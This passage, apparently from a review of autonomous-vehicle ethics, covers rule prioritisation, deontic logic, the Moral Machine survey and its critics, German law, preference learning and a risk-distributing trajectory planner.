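The planner generates possible paths, predicts the outcome of each, scores the results and picks a path that no other path beats. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares the paths on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words.

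Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and it should leave the cyclist 1.5 m of space when passing. The oncoming lane is clear, so no plan leads to a collision. The remaining rules are listed below in order of priority from left to right, with invented scores.

| Plan | Clearance shortfall | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 m | 0 s | 40 s |
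| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

With this order the car follows the cyclist until the solid line ends, because following violates only the delay rule, which ranks lowest. If the developers rank delay above the line, the car crosses, even to save a single second. They could avoid this by keeping the delay score at zero for the first 30 seconds. Censi and colleagues do something similar for obstacles, with a rule against getting stuck that ranks above the rule on keeping to the lane. If an oncoming car appears, crossing gets a positive score on the collision rule, which ranks above all of these, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

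A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. If it doesn't rank clearance against the solid line, it favors neither squeezing past nor crossing, and the manufacturer chooses. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest open. Before a car drives, its developers add priorities until the order is complete.

The team also tested a case in which a crash was unavoidable. They gave the planner of a test car travelling at 9.5 m/s false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the team ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in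 its lane. Censi and colleagues say this second rulebook reproduces the idea of responsibility in RSS. It also puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing impact speed, and a reader could easily miss that moral choice in a list of priorities.

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a fairly limited operating area. The team estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, but this estimate includes only cases that someone has thought of.

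### Strict ranking or weights?

Strict ranking gives odd results when avoiding a tiny breach of a higher rule means committing a large breach of a lower one. Suppose one plan passes the cyclist with 1.48 m to spare and spends three seconds across the line, while another leaves the full 1.50 m and spends twelve seconds there. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car must choose the second plan. It then spends nine more seconds on the wrong side of the road to gain two centimetres, which may be less than the error in its measurements.

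A weighted sum avoids this. With a penalty of 100 per metre of missing clearance and 1 per second across the line, the first plan has a total penalty of 5 and the second 12, so the car takes the first. But suppose the car meets a column of twenty cyclists, and passing them with full clearance would take 40 seconds across the line. The penalty for that is 40, whereas the penalty for staying in the lane and passing with 1.2 m of clearance is 30. The car would therefore pass the column too closely, even though the weights looked sensible for one cyclist. Strict ranking would never let the car give up clearance to spend less time across the line.

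Halder and colleagues report the same weakness in general terms: weights depend heavily on the scenario, people easily misinterpret them, and tuning them takes a lot of work. They keep the strict ranking but round the violations into steps. A simple version shows how it works. Round the violation of each of three rules to a whole number from 0 to 15, and combine them as

$$c=256\,v_1+16\,v_2+v_3$$

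Scoring one step worse on the top rule adds 256 to *c*, while the worst possible scores on the other two rules add only 255 in total. An ordinary optimiser that minimises *c* therefore respects the ranking without solving a separate problem for each rule. In Halder and colleagues' illustration, a car meets a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The best path leaves the lane, passes the vehicle without a collision and returns. It beats a path that makes more progress but never returns.

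Rounding also reduces the problem of the two centimetres. If clearance shortfalls are rounded to the nearest 10 cm, a shortfall of 2 cm counts as zero and the choice depends on the time spent across the line. But this only moves the abrupt change to 5 cm, since a shortfall of 4 cm counts as zero and one of 6 cm still outweighs any time across the line. Somebody also has to choose the step size, just as somebody has to choose weights.

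### A logic of obligation

Temporal logic describes what happens, but a duty concerns what ought to happen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, distinguish four statements that engineers easily confuse: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. If a car slides into the next lane on ice, the first statement is true but the third is not.

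"Ought" can't be written as "always". Anything that is always true is true now, so every duty would be fulfilled by definition. The logic then couldn't say what a car should do after breaking a duty, because "always *p*" and "not *p*" contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version by the philosopher John Horty that represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch is a history with a numerical value, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the car has taken it. The car sees to it that *A* holds if *A* is true in every history its action leaves open, whatever the others do. One action dominates another if it gives better results regardless of how everyone else acts. An action is optimal if nothing dominates it. The obligation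 then follows:

$$\text{the car ought to ensure }A\iff K\subseteq|A|\;\text{ for every optimal action }K$$

Here $|A|$ is the set of histories in which *A* is true.

In their example, a car can stay behind a slower one or overtake in the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. If every history in which it stays behind is better, it ought to stay behind. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it returns to its lane, so it now has a duty to return, which the logic derives without a separate rule. But if overtaking is better when the road is clear and worse when it is not, neither action dominates. Both are then optimal, and the car has only the obligations that both actions fulfil. The theory therefore gives little guidance when the car is unsure what others will do.

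An extended version, *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), translates part of RSS into this logic, including its duty not to drive aggressively and its permission to drive assertively. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derived that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, which they call clearly undesirable and a reason to refine the proposal. The result applies to the rules as they formalised them, and they stress that the formalisation involved subtle decisions. It need not contradict the RSS proof, since RSS guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision, and a car can help cause a crash for which someone else is to blame. They also wrote a program that checks whether a given controller has a given obligation, and tried it on a highway driving controller.

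### Should a car break the law to reduce risk?

Rulebooks already permit some lawbreaking, since a car that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings will cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly, in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, that traffic rules are a means to safety and that following them can sometimes increase the danger. They discuss speeding and driving onto the pavement. For example, a car overtaking a lorry that is travelling at 20 m/s might have to gain 50 m on it. That takes ten seconds in the opposite lane at 25 m/s, but under seven seconds at 27.5 m/s. If the limit is 25 m/s, speeding shortens the exposure to oncoming traffic by a third, though it makes any crash worse.

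They propose ethical goal functions rather than a special traffic code for automated cars, which they do not think would solve this. These are objective functions that public authorities define with input from citizens and other interested groups. Developers would optimise driving for that public objective but could still give their cars different characters. The functions could vary between regions and change as people learned from experience. The decision about how much risk to trade for speed or convenience would move from private companies to a public process. Censi and colleagues similarly want national regulation to rank the priorities on safety and liability after an informed public debate.

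One objection is that a car can justify breaking a rule only if it has estimated the risk correctly. Driving onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance through endangers almost nobody, but the software in Tempe misclassified a person as a vehicle, and software that makes such a mistake could judge an occupied pavement to be empty. A fixed rule against driving on pavements would still protect the people there. Another objection is that other road users rely on the rules to predict what a car will do. The verification method of Pek and colleagues computes only lawful behaviour by others, so a car that breaks the law for a good reason can leave the region that nearby cars using the method have checked. These objections favour a narrow set of exceptions, such as crossing a line when the car has confirmed that the other lane is empty, over a general licence to weigh the law against estimated risk.

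### Vague words, police officers and borders

Much of traffic law uses terms like "reasonable" or "when safe", whose meaning depends on the circumstances. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) gives "maintaining safe distance" as an example of the vague concepts that make compliance hard to monitor. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that the rules are vague because courts have to be able to decide cases even when there is little evidence.

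The usual remedy is to replace each vague term with a threshold. In the motorway rules, congestion means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less, and "slightly" faster than the lane to the left means less than 20 km/h faster. Under one test in the junction rules, a car endangers another vehicle if that vehicle is within 15 m behind it and brakes at 1 m/s² or more.

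Such a deceleration threshold can fail when the weather changes. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a driver who brakes as hard as possible slows at about 0.98 m/s². This is just below the threshold, so the test would not count the driver as endangered. A second test, based on how soon the two vehicles occupy the same area, might still detect the danger. A human judge would apply "endanger" to the icy road without a new definition.

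Police officers sometimes wave traffic through a red light. The exception is easy to write as "obey the light unless an officer signals otherwise", but to apply it, software must work out from camera images who is an officer, what the gesture means and which car it is for. The junction rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out officers' signals, pedestrians and cyclists, although Maierhofer and colleagues planned to add pedestrians and cyclists later. A car that used only these rules would have no rule for the officer, even if it read the traffic light accurately.

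Rules also differ from place to place. Censi and colleagues would start with an international rulebook and derive regional versions, for example to set which side of the road cars drive on. They prove that developers can add priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any earlier preference between outcomes. A new rule higher up can reverse such preferences. A rule that developers add after an unforeseen danger will often belong near the top, so they would have to recheck earlier decisions.

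*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) outlines a machine-readable highway code that would cover different countries and languages. It suggests running formal models of several rules in parallel to find those that may conflict. This could reveal conflicts before a car encounters them on the road, but only conflicts between rules that somebody has already written.

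### Can AI models encode the rules?

Formalising law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using AI models for some of the work. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites TR2MTL, a 2024 framework that uses a large language model to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic. A formula can be grammatically correct and still misstate the law, so lawyers would have to check the output as they did the manual translations.

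*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier instead of a formula to detect violations of social or legal expectations. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, first labelled every tenth frame of simulated driving according to whether the scene violated those expectations. The team then trained a small, fast classifier on those labels, together with a model that predicts how the scene will develop over the next 50 frames. The vision-language model is needed only for training, and the classifier runs in the car.

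They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator on three kinds of scene: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction zone and a stopped school bus. Each kind had a familiar version, with 100 clips split between training, validation and testing. Each also had a version with a different layout and appearance, with only 10 clips for training. For comparison, they had GPT-5-mini, a commercial vision-language model, judge every frame directly.

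| Measure | Classifier | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar scenes | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe frames found, familiar scenes | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy, changed scenes | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe frames found, changed scenes | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Median time per decision | 9 ms | 2,917 ms |

The speed difference matters because a car at 50 km/h travels about 40 m in 2.9 seconds. The figure for GPT-5-mini includes the time to send images over a network. The classifier also raised its first warning, on average, 2.5 seconds before the annotated start of the event.

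The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because most frames in the familiar scenes were unsafe and a program that called every frame unsafe would have scored about 62%. In the changed construction zones, the same program would have scored 58%. The classifier scored 73% there but missed nearly a quarter of the unsafe frames. A larger model did not solve the problem, since GPT-5-mini missed slightly more of them. The construction zone is also the scene where drivers take their instructions from the layout, so a new layout changes what they should do.

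The classifier also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging 8.3% of frames in 30 minutes of normal driving. A filter that ignores small fluctuations reduced this to 0.98%, which at ten frames per second is still about 176 frames in half an hour. How disruptive these would be depends on whether they come in a few clusters or many separate alarms, and on how the car responds. Cheng and colleagues mention officers' gestures as a reason for their approach but did not test them. Their system only detects a risk. They leave tests on real roads and the choice of response, such as slowing down or planning a more cautious path, to future work.

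## Who decides which moral outcomes a car should aim for?

Somebody has to choose the order of priority in a car's rulebook and decide how much each person's safety should count when the car cannot protect everyone. For guidance, researchers and governments have turned to public surveys, official codes, expert interviews and software that learns from human judgements.

### Asking the public

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue that neither engineers nor ethicists can decide alone which moral outcomes a car should aim for. Citizens who disagree with the principles in automated cars may refuse to buy the cars or accept them on the road, and then the cars cannot make anyone safer.

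The same person may want different moral outcomes from a car as a citizen than as a passenger, because a passenger could be the one harmed. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). According to the summary by Mbrice, Ali and colleagues in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), people favoured minimising total harm in the abstract but resisted it when it applied to themselves or their families.

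The three researchers then worked with Awad on the Moral Machine, an online game in ten languages. It showed visitors accidents that a car could not avoid, with one outcome if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved. In one scene, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors judged 13 accidents per session by clicking on the outcome they preferred. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

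The scenes varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and higher or lower social status. Because many scenes mixed several factors, the team estimated the effect of each one averaged over the others. For age, the measure is

$$\Delta P=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

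The result was 0.49. Visitors had to spare one side or the other, so they spared the young about three times in four. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly.

Nearly 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. Countries differed more, and when Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them by their answers, they found three clusters that differed substantially in key preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.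 Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, writes that the Southern cluster covers Latin America and countries with French influence, and that too few people in African countries took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge.

With so many answers, the random error is tiny, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. But people chose whether to visit the site, and a large sample does not correct for that. The number of respondents per country also ranged from 101 to 448,125.

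### Does the format create the preference?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to favour one side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. In their much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, people could also choose equal treatment. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, as Hölzer reports, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. However, 53.1% still preferred to spare people who were obeying traffic rules.

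The result for the number of lives is disputed. In their 2025 book on these dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, checked the supplementary data and believes Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the two figures. If he is right, most participants rejected the preference that the book presents as its most important finding. Even then, the answer would be hard to interpret, because counting each person once is also a way of treating people equally.

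The Moral Machine team replied that wording affects these answers too. The same car can be described as treating children and elderly people equally, which sounds fair, or as killing both indiscriminately. The team also released unpublished data from visitors who had set a slider for each of the nine factors after their 13 decisions. Cosmos reported in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that these data pointed to significant preferences for inequality. But each slider started at a position that reflected the visitor's earlier forced choices, so anyone who left it there counted as preferring inequality again. The sliders are therefore weak evidence against Bigman and Gray. The point about wording is stronger, but it is also a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a measurement of what the public wants.

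### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) traces how researchers turn such results into a standard of right conduct. A machine learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring software on it. When the dataset records which accident people preferred, the score measures agreement with the average respondent, and researchers describe high agreement as ethical behaviour. Awad had called the project purely descriptive, but a month after the results appeared, he and two of his co-authors published a voting-based system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating opinions.

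In the original study, however, Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion. They want policymakers to know what the public thinks so that officials can explain a decision most people would oppose. Bonnefon later explained that the team had included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy. On this view, a survey helps a government predict a backlash, but the government still has to justify its decision on other grounds.

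Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think that much of this debate starts from the wrong question. A driver in an emergency asks the moral question "what shall I do?", but a society that sets rules for millions of cars asks what "we" shall do, given our shared ends and the means available, which they call a political question. Each community would choose and rank its own ends, and a good policy would promote them. This explains why a legislature has a better claim to decide than an engineer or a philosopher. However, this approach gives less protection to a minority whose safety the community ranks low.

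Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose supporting a policy more strongly the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories, and Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, the surveys conflict on whether a car should favour the young, and so do moral theories. A Kantian would forbid any distinction between persons, while a utilitarian might favour those with more years to live. Most legal systems ban age discrimination, so human rights would break the tie in favour of ignoring age. Hölzer likes the combined proposal but notes that it leaves largely unspecified how to balance preferences and theories, and that human rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose.

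### The German code and the law of 2021

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a set of ethical rules, which Awad and colleagues describe as the only official guidance of its kind at the time. Rule 7 places human life above animal life in a dilemma, as nearly everyone in their survey did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. It also takes no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, the question that philosophers have discussed most.

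Germany's autonomous-driving law of 2021 made similar principles a property that the vehicle must have. It requires an accident-avoidance system, and Hölzer gives three requirements for its design:

- The system must avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If harm to human life is unavoidable either way, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

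The second requirement would let a car hit a parked vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian. As Hölzer describes them, none of the three requirements specifies whether the car should consider how many lives are at risk.

A developer can apparently meet the third requirement by giving the planner no information about age or gender. Current systems cannot reliably detect these characteristics, or always tell how many people are present. But the perception system can introduce unequal treatment before the planner acts. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which perception models failed to detect people at a rate about 20% higher for children than for adults. A planner that ignores age would then still put children at greater risk. To find and reduce the difference, developers have to label children in their training and test data. Small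 bodies are also harder for sensors to detect, so Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment they will accept where engineers cannot remove it.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote in a personal capacity, also argues that the first requirement restricts swerving. A car can swerve to reduce harm only if it can predict the result well enough, and other road users, some of them undetected, may react unpredictably. UN rules for automated lane keeping similarly allow evasive action only if it is at least as safe as braking and does not cause another collision or force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default. Braking by default resolves many trolley-style dilemmas without ranking the people in them, but it also means that a car will sometimes hit a larger group when swerving would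 have hit a smaller one.

In 2020 a European Commission expert group that included Bonnefon published recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that the group proposed to handle crash dilemmas through the distribution of risk and shared ethical principles. They object that this guidance assumes an unavoidable crash, whereas cars face conflicting interests every day.

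### Experts on an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts described the factors that should guide how a car plans a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted these into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort, efficiency, local norms and environmental responsibility.

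The experts then watched a video similar to the earlier example of the cyclist and the solid line. In it, a car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

Only one expert, the specialist in law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said that it should cross the lines, arguing that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, makes the cyclist nervous and tempts other drivers into risky manoeuvres. The experts disagreed about whether safety was a reason to follow or to overtake. The legal answer also depended on the country each expert had in mind. For example, one said that UK law permits overtaking a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Others expected the passenger to take the wheel and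 overtake, which is impossible in a car without controls for a human driver.

From these answers the researchers derived three principles:

- The car must always put safety first.
- If strict obedience to the law would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort, efficiency or lower emissions, the car should act pragmatically, as long as this fully maintains safety.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and a car may depart from it only within limits and for a good reason.

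These principles are more useful for daily driving than a ranking of victims, but they leave the hardest part, deciding how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. One of the experts pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. "Fully maintains safety" must therefore mean keeping the risk below some threshold. In the video, somebody would have to decide how far ahead the car must see an empty lane before it crosses the lines.

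The number of experts on each side is also weak evidence. The interviewers asked what the car would do, so only some of the experts said what it should do. Suryana and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own professional networks, and they acknowledge that the answers may reflect the regions the experts came from.

### Learning preferences from human raters

Software could also infer moral preferences from examples, so that nobody has to write them down. Mbrice and colleagues built a component for this, the Ethical Decision Head. When braking can no longer prevent a collision, it takes over and chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

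They wrote 200 collision scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. Raters saw pairs of possible manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. A reward model, which is a neural network that scores actions, then learned to predict their choices. If it gives manoeuvres *A* and *B* the scores $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers *A* is

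$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The decision software then learned by trial and error to choose actions with a high total reward, with weights of 0.7 for the learned score and 0.3 for a set of basic safety rules.

The researchers compared the software's choices with two fixed standards. The Kantian standard was always to stay on course, which the software learned reliably. They treat this result only as a check that the training worked, because a program that ignored its input would do equally well. The utilitarian standard was to hit as few pedestrians as possible. With human feedback, the software matched this standard in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When it trained directly on a reward the researchers had designed, without human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

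The results do not fully support the conclusion by Mbrice and colleagues that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the software faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". There were only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers themselves say the finding applies only to that pair. The software also never swerved left, although that was the correct utilitarian action in half of the 200 scenarios, and it did sometimes swerve right. A moral reluctance to swerve should affect both directions, so avoiding only the left looks more like a training failure. Commenting on their reward curves, the researchers say the reward model overfitted to noise in the feedback.

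The utilitarian standard is also questionable because it counts only pedestrians. A rater who also counted the passengers could disagree with it while still trying to save the most lives.

The experiment gives little information about situations outside its scenario set. The same written guide governed all 200 scenarios, so the 40 test cases are new examples of familiar kinds. The software is also given the number of pedestrians in each direction, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. Anything not included in the 40 numbers cannot affect the decision. Mbrice and colleagues accept that how well the results predict behaviour on the road is still an open question.

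### Testing morality without a correct answer

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct one, but there is no agreed correct answer to most moral dilemmas. Tang and colleagues therefore use metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input. If a simulated pedestrian changes from a man to a woman and everything else stays the same, the car should drive exactly as before. In symbols, for any two scenes $s_i$ and $s_j$,

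$$r(s_i)=r(s_j)\;\wedge\;p(s_i)\neq p(s_j)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_j)$$

Here *p* stands for protected attributes such as age, gender and skin tone, *r* for everything else in the scene, and *π* for the path the car drives. Finding a pair of scenes that breaks the rule is enough to identify a moral fault, even though nobody has said which path was right.

The researchers drew this principle and three others from the Moral Machine, the German code and theories of human values. The car should be less likely to hit a human than an animal. If one lane has fewer people than another, casualties should not exceed the number of people in that lane. If people in one lane are breaking traffic rules while those in the other are obeying them, the car should be more likely to hit the rule-breakers.

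They tested the method on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, at speeds too high for the car to stop, such as 100 km/h. In one scene, an adult stood in front of the car and a child stood in the lane to the left, and the car tended to spare the adult and hit the child. In another, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. These two cases illustrate the method, but they don't show how often the software fails or why. For example, the car may have hit the child because it tends to swerve left, which the tester could check by swapping the two pedestrians.

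The principles can also conflict. Suppose two people are crossing illegally in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other. The rule about numbers requires the car to hit the one person, but the rule about traffic law requires that it be more likely to hit the two. Tang and colleagues avoid such cases by keeping other attributes the same when they vary the numbers, so their tests cannot show how a car should weigh one principle against another. The rule about traffic law is much less settled than the one about animals. It would give less protection to jaywalkers such as the woman in Tempe.

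Since the method needs no correct answers, testers can apply it to any scene a simulator can generate, including layouts that no human has judged, so it covers more scenes than the Ethical Decision Head. But passing the tests shows only that the car is consistent. A car that drove straight on regardless of who was in front of it would pass the fairness test every time. Testers also have to know which attributes to vary. Before electric scooters became common, nobody would have thought to replace a pedestrian with a scooter rider and check whether the car protected them equally.

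## Can a car optimise a moral objective when outcomes are uncertain?

Surveys and official codes mostly address who should be hurt in a crash, but a car's planner can never predict with certainty who will be hurt. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. Any moral objective the software optimises therefore has to be about how the car distributes risk.

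Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner of this kind, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and published its code. As far as they know, it was the first planner to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group and work in general traffic rather than only in a few dilemmas.

### From candidate paths to risks

At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current state and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, depending on which requirements they meet, and calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any. The car follows the path with the lowest cost until the next time step.

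The risk to road user *i* on path *u* is the probability of a collision times the estimated harm, at the moment when that product is highest:

$$R_i(u)=\max_t\;p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so the planner cannot simply combine them and takes the maximum instead.

The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. For each future moment, it predicts a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread around it, and the planner calculates the chance that the car would collide with the road user at that moment. This calculation covers only uncertainty about other people's movements, not errors in detecting and locating them or in controlling the car.

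Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1 for the worst possible injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the impact changes a road user's velocity. For road user *A* in a collision with *B*, the change is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,v_{rel}}{m_A+m_B}$$

where *m* is mass and $v_{rel}$ is the speed of one relative to the other just before impact, which depends on both speeds and on the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A second formula, which the team fitted to American crash records, converts this change and the area of impact into a harm score. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Neither version considers age or gender, in keeping with the German rules on dilemmas, and neither counts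 damage to property.

The planner relies on perception to predict movements and to estimate harm. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, as in Tempe, the planner will predict the wrong movements and apply the harm formula for someone protected by a car body.

### Five principles in one cost function

One principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car must stay behind. For paths below the limit, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress. If no path meets the requirements, it chooses on risk alone.

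The other four principles determine the cost of risk:

$$J_{risk}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- $J_B$, for the Bayes principle, is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it also minimises the total risk.
- $J_E$, for the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between one road user and another.
- $J_M$, for the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1.
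- $J_R$, for the responsibility principle, is a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger they are in.

The weights *w* set how much each principle counts. The equality term is there because minimising total risk can leave one person with an exceptionally high share of it. The maximin principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

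To assign responsibility, the software calculates where each road user could go without breaking traffic law, much as the verification method of Pek and colleagues does. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user may be partly responsible. Motor vehicles also always carry a small share of responsibility, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. The team hopes the responsibility principle will deter people who would step in front of an automated car because they know it will stop. It concedes that the software may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

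A responsible person's risk is meant to count for less but still count, and the car should never gain by increasing it. The formula in the preprint does not quite ensure this, because it averages $J_B$ over the road users but only sums $J_R$. If there were two road users and one had a responsibility share of 0.6, the sum of the two terms would fall as that person's risk rose. Averaging both terms would correct this.

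### A choice between two paths

Suppose a car can take either of two paths past a pedestrian. Path A keeps well clear of other traffic but passes close to the pedestrian. Path B leaves the pedestrian more room but puts the passenger at some risk from an oncoming vehicle.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk to the pedestrian | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Estimated risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.035 |
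| Total risk | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Total if the pedestrian's true risk is 1.5 times the estimate | 0.090 | 0.0875 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, while one that protects the person at greatest risk picks path B. Both planners use the same facts and differ only in the principle they apply.

Now suppose the prediction network learned from people on foot and the person ahead is riding an electric scooter. If the true risk to the rider is 1.5 times the estimate on both paths, path B has the lower total risk, but the planner that minimises total risk still chooses path A because it has only the estimates. Path B has the lower total whenever the true risk to the rider is more than 1.4 times the estimate. The planner that protects the person at greatest risk chooses path B, which remains the better choice by that standard however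 badly the network underestimates the risk to the rider. That planner would also choose wrongly if the network overestimated the risk by a large enough margin.

The weights matter just as much. On the original estimates, the average risk is 0.030 on path A and 0.035 on path B, while the difference between the two people's risks is 0.060 on path A and zero on path B. A planner that uses only these two terms chooses path B when equality has more than a twelfth of the weight of average risk.

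The maximin term counts only the greatest harm, regardless of its probability. Suppose the pedestrian faces a 10% chance of a harm of 0.6 on path A, and a 5% chance of a harm of 0.7 on path B, because the car would be going faster. The passenger faces a 7% chance of a harm of 0.5 on path B. The maximin term favours path A, even though path B has the lower maximum risk. If all the weights are 1, nobody is responsible for the danger and the exponent *γ* is 1, the risk cost is 0.690 for path A and 0.735 for path B, so the planner picks path A. If *γ* is 10, the costs are 0.096 and 0.063, and it picks path B. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, and the choice of *γ*, which looks technical, can determine who bears the risk.

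### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark for motion planning. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and highways in several parts of the world. Some came from recorded traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. The team gave all the principles equal weight and compared the results with those of a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner, which did not account for risk.

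Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the team compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner put its own car at about the same or slightly more risk and other people at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision harms them more.

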